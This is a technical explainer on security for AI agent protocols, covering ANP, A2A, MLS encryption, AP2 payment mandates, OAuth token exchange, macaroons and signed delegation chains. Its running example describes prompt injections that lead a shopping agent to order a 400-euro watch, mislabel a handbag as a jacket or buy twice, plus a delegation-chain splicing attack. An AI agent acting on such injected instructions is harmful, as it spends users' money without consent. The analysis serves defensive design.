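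The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source alternative to A2A, identifies agents by *decentralised identifiers*, or DIDs. A DID is a string that points to a document containing its owner's public keys. ANP's version, did:wba, still depends on domain names. For example, did:wba:agent.example.com:alice points to a file on agent.example.com, so whoever controls that domain can replace Alice's keys.

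A draft from a W3C Community Group, which is not a W3C standard and still has placeholders for some sections, describes the login. The client signs a nonce, the time, the name of the service and its own DID:

s = Sign(sk, SHA-256(JCS({nonce, timestamp, service, did})))

JCS is the same canonicalization scheme that A2A uses for cards. The service looks up the DID, verifies the signature and can then return an ordinary bearer token for later requests. The signature proves that the client holds its key at login, but it doesn't cover the order. Someone who can alter requests at a gateway could still change the price, and a thief could still steal the token.

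ANP's developers have since added signatures on the requests themselves. The documentation for *anp*, the protocol's Rust library, lists RFC 9421 "origin proofs" for ANP request objects. In the library's code, these objects consist of a method, metadata and a body, and the proof includes a digest of the content.

IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026), another draft, simplifies key discovery further by letting a client put its public key directly in the request. The merchant can then recognise a returning client without knowing who it is, which might be enough for a discount but not for credit.

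### Encryption between agents

Signing a message doesn't hide its contents, so the broker's hosting company or an outside firm's gateway could read Ana's address in a signed order as easily as in an unsigned one. In *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, Chapman (2026) proposes to prevent this with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a 2023 IETF standard for encrypted group chats.

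In Chapman's version, the merchant's agent publishes single-use packages of public keys. The shopping agent downloads one, creates a two-member group and sends the merchant's agent a welcome message that only it can decrypt. Both agents can then compute the same message keys, which they replace during the session. An attacker who breaks in later can't read old messages whose keys the agents have deleted, and loses access once the agents have exchanged fresh keys. A2A carries the encrypted messages like any other data.

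Each encrypted message contains a signed object, which Chapman calls a Governed Object. The object includes an ID, the issuer's DID, the time, the data and its type, a purpose and usually an expiry. The DID encodes the public key directly, so a receiver can verify the signature offline, years later, even if the issuer's servers no longer exist. Chapman advises writing prices as text or in whole cents, because programming languages differ in how they write decimal numbers, and a single changed digit makes the signature invalid.

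The receiver checks, in this order:

1. the object's structure;
2. its signature;
3. that the issuer is also the MLS member that sent it;
4. the expiry;
5. that it has not accepted the same ID from this issuer before;
6. that the purpose is on a list that the receiver set itself.

The third check is easy to forget. In a group with the shopping agent, the broker and the merchant, the broker could send an object that the shopping agent had signed in another conversation. The signature would be valid even though the shopping agent had not sent the object to this group.

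The purpose field might allow the merchant to use Ana's address for delivery only. A marketing program that follows the rules would then reject the object, but one that ignores them can still read the address, because it has the decrypted text. Chapman says this plainly, but also argues that the signed record turns an undetectable breach into an attributable one. That claim is too strong because, although the record shows the terms under which the merchant received the address, someone still has to find out that the merchant broke them.

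Governed Objects also have no field for the receiver. Inside MLS, the third check mostly makes up for this, because a merchant that forwards the broker's object to a second shop is not its issuer and so fails the check. But the draft also allows unencrypted objects, to which that check doesn't apply. If the merchant forwarded one of these, the second shop would not have seen the object's ID before, so it would accept the order unless the data named the intended shop.

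In the July 2026 version, Chapman lists five requirements that the working software did not yet meet, including the third check and the rejection of replays. All five gaps were discovered only while the specification was being written. Test cases based on the specification revealed another bug, which let a sender keep a short-lived object valid indefinitely by adding a second, later expiry date. The signature covered that date too, so every other check passed.

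The schemes differ a good deal in what their signatures must cover:

| Scheme | Receiver | Time | Nonce or unique ID | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | No | No | No | The whole card | Optional part of A2A 1.0 |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Yes | Optional | Optional | IETF working group draft, September 2026 |
| ANP login | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | W3C community group draft |
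| Governed Object | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Individual IETF draft, August 2026 |

Chapman's draft had reached its fourth version by 1 August 2026. It is one person's submission, intended as experimental, and no working group has adopted it. Other projects are working on encryption between agents. Chang (2026) describes a design from the ANP community for direct messages, groups and file transfers. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* uses the Signal protocol, best known from the messaging app, and defers MLS to a later version with group support. Without an added signature, a Signal message gives an outsider no more proof than TLS does.

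All of these designs conflict with gateways that inspect traffic. With MLS, a gateway like Affinidi's would see only the endpoints, sizes and times of messages, so it could read neither Ana's address nor an attacker's prompt injection. Chapman considers an intermediary that can read everything part of the problem, but a merchant's security team may see it as protection because it can block known prompt injections, stop customer data from leaking and keep records for auditors.

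The merchant can get around this in three ways. It can move the inspection into the agent, after decryption, though every agent then needs its own filter. It can accept signed but unencrypted objects, which a gateway can read but can't alter without detection, though Chapman's draft forbids this for personal data wherever MLS is available. Or it can end the encrypted session at its own gateway. For most shops the last option seems best, because the order is meant for the merchant and outsiders still can't read it in transit. Ending the session there makes less sense if another company runs the gateway.

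The broker, however, can't find Ana a jacket without reading her request, so encryption between the shopping agent and the merchant would work only for details the broker doesn't need, such as her address.

### What a signature proves in a dispute

Engineers often say that digital signatures provide *non-repudiation*, meaning that the signer can't later deny having signed. Suppose Ana's bank receives the order for the 400-euro watch with a valid signature from her shopping agent. To conclude that Ana should pay, the bank has to accept a series of claims, and the signature establishes only the first:

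- Someone used the shopping agent's private key to sign this text.
- The company behind the shopping agent had sole control of the key at the time.
- The agent was working properly, with no bug and no prompt injection.
- Ana wanted the watch.

Even the second claim is hard to settle long afterwards. The company might say that a thief stole the key in May. The order is dated April, but the signer writes the date, so a thief could have backdated it. The bank would need other evidence, such as a record that an independent party made when the signature first appeared. It would also need proof that the key belonged to the company in April, which may be hard to find if the company has since changed keys and deleted the old one from its website. A DID that contains the key gives the bank the key itself, but the bank still has to learn who held it.

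A signature doesn't make the content true, either. If the merchant signs a statement that the jacket is pure wool, the signature gives Ana no reason to believe the statement. It does let her prove that the merchant's key signed it, which helps her if the jacket turns out to be polyester.

The broker may want evidence too, in case the merchant denies receiving the order. RFC 9421 lets the merchant sign its response together with parts of the request, including the digest of the order. Signing only the broker's signature value isn't safe. With some algorithms, an attacker can construct a key that makes the same value valid for a different order. The attacker can then send that order to the merchant and pass the signed response back to the broker as if it were about the original. The merchant's signature should cover the same request fields that the broker signed.

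To use a signature later, the parties also have to keep the content it covers. For a signed HTTP request, this means the exact body, the address and every covered header, because nobody can rebuild M without them. A signed object is easier to store because the text and its signature stay together.

Companies can avoid much of the argument by contract. The broker and the merchant can agree that the broker pays for any order signed with its key, even if a thief or a prompt injection caused the order. The merchant then doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. Ana has made no such agreement with the merchant, and the order for the watch wasn't signed with her key.

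## How a user's consent is recorded apart from the agent's messages

The signature on the order for the 400-euro watch doesn't prove to the merchant that Ana consented, because her agent signed it. The merchant needs evidence from Ana herself that a manipulated agent could not have produced. Ana can approve a list of permissions on an OAuth consent screen, answer a question while an A2A task waits, or sign the terms of the purchase.

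### Permission from a consent screen

In OAuth's authorization code flow, Ana signs in at an authorization server, such as one run by a shop where she has an account, and clicks "Allow" under a list of scopes. The server sends her browser back to the shopping agent's software with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The agent never receives Ana's password, and she can usually withdraw the permission later on the server's website.

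The server produces the consent screen, so a prompt injection in the agent can't change what Ana reads there. But she reads it too early. According to the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for a new authorization protocol, developers of ordinary software know in advance which services it will call, whereas agents discover services as they work and may need a decision long after the user has left. AGNTCY adds that the OAuth flow doesn't tie a token to one task or end it when the task ends. Developers also request unnecessary scopes in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web, according to a finding by Dimova and colleagues cited in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025).

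AGNTCY has sketched a more precise token, which lists the permitted action and resource in a field called authorization_details. A shop's server could write "one jacket, at most 120 euros" in such a field, and the merchant could then reject an order for a watch.

But the server, not Ana, signs the token. Suppose her bank examines it a year later. If the token is a signed document, the bank can verify that the server issued it for her account with those permissions. Many tokens are just random strings that only the server can look up. Either way, the bank has to trust the server's owner that Ana clicked "Allow". That may be good enough if the owner is neutral, but not if the owner is the shop, which wants to keep her money.

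### Asking in the middle of a task

A2A 1.0 lets an agent pause a task to request authorization. The merchant's agent changes the task's state to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and explains what it needs. If the broker can't provide this, it sets the same state on its own task for the shopping agent, so the request reaches Ana. As AGNTCY points out, she then knows both what she originally asked for and what an agent several steps away is now requesting permission to do, and she needs both to judge the request.

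A2A does not define what Ana sends back. The working draft that AGNTCY quotes leaves the grant's scope, format, validity and revocation to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. It also forbids agents to treat the change in the task's state as permission by itself, or to assume that a credential for one message covers later messages in the same task. These rules are sensible because the broker could otherwise say that Ana had agreed when it had not asked her.

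The grant therefore determines what a third party can check afterwards. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a working product for the older A2A version 0.3. The product checks each message for a second access token and, if there is none, replies with details of where to get one. The token comes from an ordinary OAuth flow, so the bank would again have to rely on what the server reports. The product also expects the token inside the message body, although AGNTCY recommends sending sensitive credentials outside A2A messages.

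DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes stronger evidence. In this design, the merchant's agent asks the user's wallet app for a signed credential, such as a digital identity card. The wallet signs its answer together with a nonce from the request, so an auditor can later verify which credential the holder presented and for which request. The A2A project has hosted the design since May 2026 as a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which is experimental.

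A signed answer of this kind proves that Ana's wallet presented her identity card, but it doesn't by itself show that she agreed to pay 115 euros. DSR Corporation also allows an agent to control its own wallet, in which case Ana might not see the request. To record her consent to the purchase, the wallet has to show her the terms and then sign them.

### AP2's five roles

AP2, the payment protocol, makes the signed terms the centre of its design. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. AP2 defines five roles:

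- The *shopping agent* finds products, assembles the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The *credential provider*, for example a digital wallet, holds Ana's payment methods and releases a payment token for a purchase.
- The *merchant* sets the price, signs the basket and delivers the goods.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the merchant.
- The *trusted surface* shows Ana the terms and obtains her approval.

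One company can play several or all of these five roles. Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to use a language model, the merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use one, and the trusted surface must not. The trusted surface could be a screen in Ana's banking app, her phone's operating system or a deterministic part of the shopping agent's own app.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats agents as potential attackers. If a model wrote the approval screen, the web page that tricked Ana's agent into ordering a watch might also trick the model into describing the watch as a jacket. The design limits what the agent can do with Ana's approval, even if an attacker controls the agent.

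### Two mandates and the hash that links them

Ana's approval is split into two parts because the merchant doesn't need her card details and her bank doesn't need to know which clothes she is buying. The Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network.

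A hash links the two. When the basket is ready, the merchant signs it. Call the signed basket C. Both mandates then contain

h = SHA-256(C),

which AP2 calls checkout_hash in one mandate and transaction_id in the other. If someone attaches the payment for the jacket to a basket with a watch, the hashes don't match and the payment should fail. In a dispute, an investigator who has both mandates can use h to show that they belong together.

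Someone who guesses the basket's contents can also use the hash to confirm the guess. A credential provider could ask the merchant for a basket with the same jacket and compare the hashes. To prevent this, AP2 requires randomness in the merchant's signature or in the basket itself, so that identical purchases produce different hashes.

Each mandate can be *closed*, authorizing one particular basket or payment, or *open*, setting conditions for a later one. An open mandate must also contain the public key of the agent that may use it.

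Conditions can reveal more than a merchant should know. Suppose Ana allows her agent to buy from any of three shops. AP2 uses a format called SD-JWT, which replaces each shop in the signed text with a hash,

d = SHA-256(salt, shop),

where the salt is a random value. The agent gives each merchant only the salt and text for that merchant's own entry. The merchant recomputes d, finds it in the signed mandate and learns nothing about the other two shops except perhaps how many there are. The trusted surface may add decoy hashes to hide the number as well. This technique, *selective disclosure*, protects Ana from curious merchants but not from her own agent, which holds all the salts and decides what to reveal.

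Some of the underlying formats are unfinished. SD-JWT is a published internet standard. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) defines a credential format that builds on it, but this was still an IETF draft in August 2026. The method for chaining an agent's signature to a user's comes from an individual draft by one engineer.

### Ana approves the final basket

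In the simpler case, Ana is looking at her phone when the agent finds the jacket. For simplicity, this example leaves out the broker for now, and the shopping agent deals with the merchant directly.

1. The shopping agent and the merchant assemble a basket with one jacket at 115 euros. The merchant signs it, which produces C.
2. The shopping agent chooses one of Ana's cards from the credential provider.
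3. It drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays the terms. Ana approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
5. The shopping agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The shopping agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate against the basket and starts the payment.
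7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

The agent carries the mandates between the other parties but can't change them without invalidating the signatures. A year later, the bank can verify which terms the surface signed, which basket the merchant signed and what happened to the payment.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page could often replace this procedure, because Ana is there to approve the purchase anyway. But such a page doesn't usually leave her with signed evidence.

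### Ana signs limits and leaves

Now suppose the jacket costs 140 euros today and Ana wants it if the price falls to 120 or less within a week. No final basket exists yet, so she signs two open mandates. Shortened a little, they look like this:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
{"vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "checkout.line_items", "items": [
     {"id": "line_1", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
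       {"id": "JKT-204", "title": "Blue rain jacket"}]}]},
   {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants", "allowed": [
     {"id": "m-1", "name": "Merchant"}]}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": "(shopping agent's public key)"},
 "exp": 1797069600}

Open Payment Mandate
{"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000},
   {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
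     {"id": "m-1", "name": "Merchant"}]},
   {"type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id":
      "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)"}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": "(shopping agent's public key)"},
 "exp": 1797069600}
```

The maximum is in cents, the cnf field identifies the agent's key, and exp is the expiry time. The last constraint stops the agent from using Ana's payment limit for an unrelated purchase.

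Five days later the price drops to 115 euros and the merchant signs a basket. The shopping agent now closes both mandates itself. Let O be an open mandate with Ana's approval and sk the agent's private key. The agent computes

K = Sign(sk, [closed mandate, SHA-256(O), receiver, time, nonce])

and sends O and K together. The receiver first verifies O, which establishes the conditions and the agent's public key. It then uses that key to verify K, and the hash of O inside K confirms that the agent was acting under these conditions and not some others. A thief who copies O can't use it without the agent's private key.

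The merchant doesn't have to accept this. If it can't tell whether the basket meets Ana's conditions, it can return an error and ask her to approve the final basket herself.

### What each company checks

AP2 assigns different checks to different companies:

| Who checks | What it receives | What it must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The signatures are valid and come from a source it trusts; h matches the current basket; the basket meets every condition |
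| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment Mandate | The signatures are valid and come from a source it trusts; the payment meets every condition, such as the maximum amount |
| Payment processor | Payment token | The token is for this basket, for example because it contains a Payment Mandate with the right h |
| Whoever investigates a dispute | Both mandates and both receipts | The mandates still pass these checks; h matches the basket when recalculated; each receipt contains the hash of the right closed mandate |

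The merchant now rejects the watch order because the watch isn't on Ana's list, and the credential provider rejects it because 400 euros is over her limit. The order for the 180-euro jacket fails as well. This improves on the signed order, because a prompt injection that arrives after Ana has signed can't change her conditions.

AP2 puts the price limit in the Payment Mandate, so the merchant doesn't need to know that Ana would have paid 120 euros. But in AP2's example, the payment token contains the mandates and passes through the merchant on its way to the processor, so her limit stays private only if the token hides it from the merchant.

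The documentation is also inconsistent about currency units, which could lead to expensive mistakes. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example just below the definition gives a maximum of 100.50 dollars. A later example uses 20000 for 200 dollars. If Ana's wallet writes 12000 for 120 euros and a credential provider reads it as 12,000 euros, the price check will accept the watch. The sample software uses mock payment providers, so it might not expose such a disagreement between real companies.

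### Two jackets from one mandate

Suppose Ana's mandate allows one jacket from either of two shops, and a prompt injection makes her agent order from both. Each order meets her conditions on its own, and neither shop can see the other's order.

AP2 forbids a shopping agent from reusing an open mandate unless it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But the rule applies to the agent, and one version of it is addressed to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which means the language model. Relying on the model to follow the rule makes little sense in a design that treats the model as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors are better placed to notice a second payment, but AP2 makes rejecting it optional ("MAY").

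Developers can do better by keeping the agent's private key in ordinary code, which records every mandate it closes and refuses to sign a second one. AP2 suggests, but doesn't require, that such code check each mandate before signing. The code would stop a prompt injection, but not a dishonest company running the agent or a thief who steals the key.

In those cases, someone on the payment side has to keep count. AP2 already needs this for purchases that Ana allows her agent to repeat, because nobody can enforce "at most 12 payments" or a total budget without a record of earlier payments. It would be reasonable to require credential providers to accept each open Payment Mandate only once unless it allows repeats. But if Ana lets her agent choose between cards from different providers, those providers would have to share their records.

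A strict rule also means that the agent has to wait if the merchant's receipt gets lost, and the jacket may sell out elsewhere in the meantime.

### Who signs for Ana

The trusted surface signs the mandates, but AP2 offers two answers to whose key it uses.

In the *user credential* model, an issuer such as Ana's bank gives her wallet a credential linked to a private key. The wallet signs with this key after she approves. Merchants trust the issuer to give credentials only to wallets that ask for consent properly. Ana can use the same credential with many agents.

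In the *trusted agent provider* model, Ana needs no credential. The company behind the shopping agent shows her the terms on its own screen, then signs with its own key. Each merchant keeps a list of companies whose signatures it accepts. The company must prevent the agent from reaching the key except through the trusted surface. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation follow this model, with a signing key named "agent-provider-key-1".

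The second model is easier to launch because nobody has to give millions of shoppers credentials first. But it gives much weaker evidence in a dispute between Ana and the company. If she denies that she approved the watch, the mandate only proves that the company said she did, and the company may be the one at fault. An OAuth server's token has the same weakness, although a mandate states the terms in more detail. AP2 calls the mandates and receipts together a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction". In this model, the merchant can hold the company to its signature but can't do the same with Ana, because she hasn't signed anything.

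The user credential model has a different weakness. The text on the screen may differ from the signed text. In AP2's example, the agent sends the wallet two objects, one with the merchant's name, the price and a table of items for the confirmation screen, and the other with the mandates. A manipulated agent could put the jacket in the first object and the watch in the second. To prevent this, the wallet has to create the screen from the mandates or compare the two objects. AP2 says that the trusted surface displays the content of the mandates, but the example includes no comparison, so a developer who copied it carelessly could build a wallet with this weakness.

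### Whether the limits match what Ana meant

Ana asked for a blue rain jacket. AP2 0.2 has only two built-in conditions for a basket: a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items. It has eight for payments, which cover things like the amount, the card and the date. Neither set covers a garment's fit, its delivery date or the right to return it. The agent therefore has to turn Ana's request into product numbers before she signs.

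This works better when the user wants a particular jacket than when they describe one loosely. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price limit is easy to enforce, but the built-in conditions let the agent express "near the main stage" only by listing the acceptable tickets. Developers can define new conditions, and a merchant must reject a mandate that contains one it doesn't recognise. Rejection is the safe choice, but it means a new condition is of little use until merchants support it.

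Each item in the list has a number and a title. Merchants compare only the number, but Ana will probably read only the title. If a prompt injection reaches the agent before she signs, the agent could write "Blue rain jacket" next to the number of a 119-euro handbag. A final basket contains the merchant's own signed description when Ana approves it, but an open mandate has none when she signs it. A trusted surface could protect her by looking up the product number in the merchant's catalogue, but AP2 doesn't require this lookup.

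Software that matches items to a user's requirements one at a time can wrongly reject a valid basket. Suppose Ana wants two jackets, one red or blue and the other red, and the basket holds one of each color. If the software assigns the red jacket to the first requirement, only the blue one is left for the second, and the check fails. AP2 therefore suggests a standard method, maximum flow, which finds a valid assignment whenever there is one. The check also rejects a basket with anything extra, so a merchant can't add paid gift wrapping.

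AP2 claims that the conditions keep the worst effects of a prompt injection "strictly bounded". This is true if the agent goes wrong after Ana has signed sensible limits and someone stops it from using the mandate twice. If the agent drafted bad limits, her protection depends on whether she notices them on the screen, which user studies would need to test.

Ana may also change her mind. If she finds a jacket in town on the second day, the open mandate stays valid until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry, and its sample mandates last an hour, but waiting for a lower price can take weeks. Shopping agents SHOULD let users manage their active mandates. A separate wallet could also offer this, but AP2 does not specify a method, so Ana may have to rely on the agent to stop.

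The open mandate names the shopping agent's key, so the broker can't close it, and AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The broker could still find the jacket and bring the merchant's signed basket back for the shopping agent to approve. For most purchases this is probably better, because the broker never gains the power to spend Ana's money. But it works only if the shopping agent is online to approve the basket. A broker that has to act alone needs a way to receive part of Ana's authority.

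### Verifiable Intent and the work at FIDO

Mastercard and Google have developed a second consent format, Verifiable Intent. According to the project's own description, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, it has two modes that closely resemble AP2's. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits, and the agent chooses products and creates the checkout.

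The user's consent is recorded in layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, an issuer signs the first layer, a credential that links the customer to a payment method for about a year, and the customer then signs the second, which contains the purchase terms. Autonomous mode adds a third layer for the agent's choices. Both modes start from the issuer's credential, as AP2's user credential model does, so evidence of the customer's consent doesn't depend only on the claims of the company that runs the agent.

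Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two projects as complementary, with AP2 defining how the parties create and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent defining how they prove it. The projects overlap somewhat, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls Verifiable Intent a "tamper-proof log", which overstates the protection, since signatures reveal changes to a record but can't stop anyone from deleting it. A shared format would still be useful, because without one a merchant might have to support several definitions of "at most 120 euros".

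Mastercard has published the specification and a first implementation as open source, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*. Like AP2, the specification is now a starting point for the FIDO Alliance's Payments Technical Working Group. In April 2026 the Alliance formed another group, the Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, whose leaders include members from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Okta. The aims listed in the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* include letting agents sign in for users without holding their passwords and letting users revoke that access.

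In September 2026, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, was still unresolved.

Ana's bank must also receive the evidence before it can use it in approving the charge. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. Merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share what a customer authorized an agent to do, and the framework would give them access to that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

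### The case for putting consent into A2A

In July 2025, before version 1.0 of A2A, Louck and colleagues proposed building consent into the protocol itself. A consent field in messages or tasks would state which data an agent wants to share, why and with whom. A task state called USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED would stop all work until the user agrees.

In one example, an agent books a holiday for a user. The agent first asks the user for permission to share only the free dates in their calendar. It then asks for approval to spend 1,000 dollars on a hotel, 500 on a flight and 50 on a taxi. The bank issues a token that covers only these payments and expires after five minutes. Before the bank pays, it asks the user to confirm with a text-message code or a fingerprint. A single approval covers the whole series of bookings, because people who face too many requests may start approving them without reading.

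The proposal covers more than AP2. Version 0.2 of AP2 defines mandates only for checkouts and payments, although its developers say that others could apply their authorization model more generally. Ana might also want to control who sees her calendar or passport, and if consent were part of A2A, every agent would have to stop and ask for it.

Agents write A2A messages and change the state of A2A tasks, so an agent under a prompt injection could fill in the consent field or resume the task without asking Ana. Louck and colleagues argue that the new state would provide verifiable evidence of her approval, but a state change carries no signature from her. Their own experiment also gives reason for doubt, because one agent easily persuaded another to reveal information it had been instructed to keep secret. The strongest protection in their holiday example comes from the bank, which contacts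 the user directly and doesn't have to trust either agent.

A2A 1.0 added a state, TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, that already does most of what the proposed one would do. A2A still lacks a standard answer to the request, and a signed mandate could serve as one. The merchant's agent would pause the task, Ana would approve the terms on a trusted surface, and the mandate would travel back through the same chain of agents. A dishonest broker could delay or drop the mandate, but couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature.

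## How a user's authority passes through several agents

A broker that buys the jacket on its own needs part of Ana's authority, and the merchant needs a way to check how much authority the broker has. The broker's credentials don't show this, and the broker can't use AP2's open mandate because that mandate names the shopping agent's key.

With one hop, the merchant could ask the shopping agent for Ana's token or mandate. A second hop puts another agent between the merchant and the agent that deals with Ana, so those two never communicate directly.

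If a contract makes the broker liable for its mistakes, the merchant can rely on the broker's claim to be acting for the user, as a hotel does when a travel agency books for a guest. This works less well when the merchant and broker have no existing relationship.

### The confused deputy

Like the merchant's agent that can issue refunds, an honest broker can become a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

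The compiler had permissions from two parties, and when it opened a file it had no way to specify whose permission it was using.

The broker is in the same position. Its token lets it change the delivery address of any order it has placed with the merchant. Suppose another customer, Ben, tells the broker to send order 7, which is Ana's jacket, to his address. If the broker's language model passes the request on without checking that the order is Ben's, the merchant redirects the parcel, because the token is valid and comes from the company that placed the order.

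To prevent this, the broker can send Ben's authority with his request instead of relying on its own. The merchant can then see that Ben has no rights over order 7. But a broker that stores both customers' credentials might still attach Ana's credential to Ben's request, so ordinary code, not the language model, should choose which credential to send.

### A new token for each hop

In OAuth, an authorization server can issue a new token for each hop. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), also known as RFC 8693, defines the procedure. The shopping agent calls the broker with a token that represents Ana. The broker sends this token to the server as the *subject token*, adds one of its own as the *actor token*, and names the merchant as the place where it will use the result. The server checks both, applies its own policy and issues something like this:

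```
{"iss": "https://login.example",
 "aud": "https://agent.merchant.example",
 "sub": "ana",
 "scope": "orders:create",
 "exp": 1796464860,
 "act": {"sub": "broker",
         "act": {"sub": "shopping-agent"}}}
```

The `sub` field names Ana. The outer `act` field names the broker, which is acting now, and the inner one names the shopping agent, which acted earlier. The merchant now knows whom the order is for, if it trusts login.example.

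If the broker sends no actor token, the new token can identify only Ana, so the merchant can't tell the broker from Ana. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation.

Under the standard, a merchant making an access decision MUST consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Any earlier actors are "informational only", so the merchant can't refuse an order because it distrusts an agent earlier in the chain. This rule is sensible because nobody has signed the earlier steps separately. The server typically copies them from the token it received.

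*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an anonymous analysis from February 2026 researched with the help of two AI models, describes how the history can become false. Suppose the broker uses a courier's agent for Ben's orders and finds the courier's token in a shared log. The broker then sends the server Ana's token as the subject and the courier's as the actor. Both tokens are genuine, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server therefore signs a token that records the broker passing Ana's authority to the courier, although the courier had no part in Ana's job.

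The broker already had Ana's token, so it mainly gains the use of the courier's name. It may reach services that only couriers can use, and the logs will attribute its actions to the courier. The analysis also counts cases in which the courier willingly hands over its token. Including these cases is less convincing, because the broker has then really delegated to the courier, whether or not Ana would have approved.

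An optional field called may_act helps by listing who may act for Ana. But when the shopping agent gets her token, it may not yet know which broker it will use. Two drafts try to make the history more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check it, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts* proposes signed evidence for each earlier hop, so that the merchant doesn't have to trust that the latest server copied the chain faithfully.

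RFC 8693 also doesn't require attenuation, the rule that authority can only shrink as it is passed on. The server decides whether the new token has a narrower scope than the old one.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without asking the issuer. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. It uses a chain of message authentication codes (MACs), in which each tag becomes the key for the next one.

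Suppose Ana's credential provider, the company that stores her card, has a secret key k. It creates a macaroon with an identifier, id, and computes

t₀ = MAC(k, id)

Anyone who holds the latest tag can add a restriction c, which the literature calls a *caveat*, by computing

tᵢ = MAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

and passing on the new tag instead of the old one. For the jacket, three parties each add a restriction:

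1. The provider adds Ana's limit, t₁ = MAC(t₀, "at most 120 euros"), and gives t₁ to the shopping agent.
2. The shopping agent computes t₂ = MAC(t₁, "only at merchant.example") and gives t₂ to the broker.
3. The broker computes t₃ = MAC(t₂, "before 18:00 today") and gives t₃ to the merchant.

Each party also passes on id and the list of restrictions added so far. When the merchant asks for payment, the provider recomputes all four tags, starting from k. If its final tag equals t₃ and the purchase meets all three restrictions, the provider pays.

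Suppose the merchant wants to charge the card tomorrow. To remove the time limit, it would have to present t₂, which it never received. It can't compute t₂ from t₃, because t₃ is a MAC computed with t₂ as the key, and a MAC doesn't reveal its key. The broker can still use t₂, since it added the time limit itself, but it can't remove the restriction to one shop without t₁. The shopping agent can't remove Ana's price limit without t₀.

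The broker also can't raise the limit by adding a looser restriction. If it appends "at most 400 euros", the limit stays at 120 euros because the provider requires every restriction to hold.

Macaroons share the weakness of all MACs. The merchant needs k to verify t₃, but with k it could also make a new macaroon with no restrictions. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, calls every verifier "a potential forger". Macaroons therefore suit a single service that checks its own tokens, as the provider does here. They are also bearer tokens unless a restriction ties them to a key.

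Prakash also considers caveats too simple for time limits and budgets. This objection is weaker, because a caveat is text that the issuer's software interprets, and that software can compare times and amounts.

### Signed chains

A signed chain needs no shared secret. Each party signs a statement that names the next party's key:

D₁ = Sign(Ana's key, [shopping agent's public key, one jacket, at most 120 euros])

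D₂ = Sign(shopping agent's key, [SHA-256(D₁), broker's public key, only at merchant.example])

D₃ = Sign(broker's key, [SHA-256(D₂), the order, receiver, time, nonce])

The merchant checks D₁ with Ana's public key, which it might get from her bank. D₁ gives it the shopping agent's key to check D₂, and D₂ gives it the broker's key to check D₃. The broker can't leave out D₂, because D₁ gives authority only to the shopping agent's key. Ana's bank can repeat these checks a year later if it has kept the keys and the statements.

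Valid signatures don't guarantee attenuation. If the shopping agent writes "at most 400 euros" in D₂, its signature is still valid, and the merchant has to notice that Ana's limit was lower. Under the safest rule, which macaroons use, the order has to satisfy every statement in the chain, so a looser statement has no effect.

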